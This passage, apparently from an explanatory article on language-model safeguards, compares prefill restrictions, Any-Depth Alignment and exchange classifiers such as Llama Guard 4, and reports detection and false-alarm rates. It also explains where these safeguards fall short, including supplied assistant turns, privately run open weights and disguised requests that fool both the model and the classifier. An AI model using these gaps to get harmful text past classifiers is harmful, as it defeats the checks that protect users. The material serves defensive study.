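A restriction like this blocks the most direct way to put a harmful opening in a hosted model's reply. It doesn't protect models with public weights, because anyone who runs one controls the whole context, and it doesn't stop a model from writing a harmful opening itself. Programming interfaces also commonly let callers supply earlier turns of a conversation, including the assistant's, so callers still have some control over what the model appears to have said earlier.

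Any-Depth Alignment has a similar limit. The provider has to control the program that generates the text, because a user who runs the model privately can switch off the checks. The classifier version also needs access to the model's activations, which outside developers don't get from a hosted service. The 20-token version can work without that access.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

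Companies can also use a separate model to check the conversation. An exchange classifier takes the request and the reply together and estimates

P(harmful | request, reply so far)

A classifier predicts a label instead of the next words of the reply, so a harmful beginning doesn't lead it to continue the harm. Additional harmful text usually makes the reply easier to classify, whereas the same text makes a shallowly aligned chat model less likely to refuse.

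Reading both the request and the reply matters because either can be misleading alone. A list of household chemicals is harmless in a reply about cleaning but may be harmful in one about poisoning someone. A disguised request may look innocent until the reply shows its purpose. The classifiers that Howard and colleagues tested read only the request, and in one case they would have held back 77% of the benchmark requests that the chat model didn't refuse. Some of those requests were harmful, so not all of the 77% were false alarms, but the figure shows how far a classifier's judgement of the request can differ from the chat model's behaviour.

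In the tests with 500 harmful tokens, the two separate classifiers that Zhang and colleagues highlight, Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian 3.3, caught between 91% and 99.6% of harmful replies. On harmless text, Llama Guard flagged 1.3% of the requests in XSTest, which are designed to sound dangerous, and 13.2% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Granite Guardian flagged 8.6% and 3.1%, respectively. A developer therefore needs to measure false alarms on the kind of text a product will handle, as well as on requests that sound dangerous.

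A classifier that runs only on finished replies has to delay them or let the user see harmful text before it can stop it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers include one that scores the reply at every token and can stop it partway through. This limits how much harmful text the user sees, but the classifier has to score sentences before they are complete, when a warning and an instruction may begin with the same words.

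A separate classifier helps most when its errors differ from the chat model's. If the chat model gives a harmful reply to 1% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5% of those replies, 0.05% of harmful requests still get a harmful reply. But a disguise that works on the chat model may also work on the classifier. If the classifier misses 50% of the harmful replies instead, the rate rises to 0.5%. Testing the classifier on ordinary harmful text would not reveal this, so developers have to test it on the harmful replies that the chat model actually produces.
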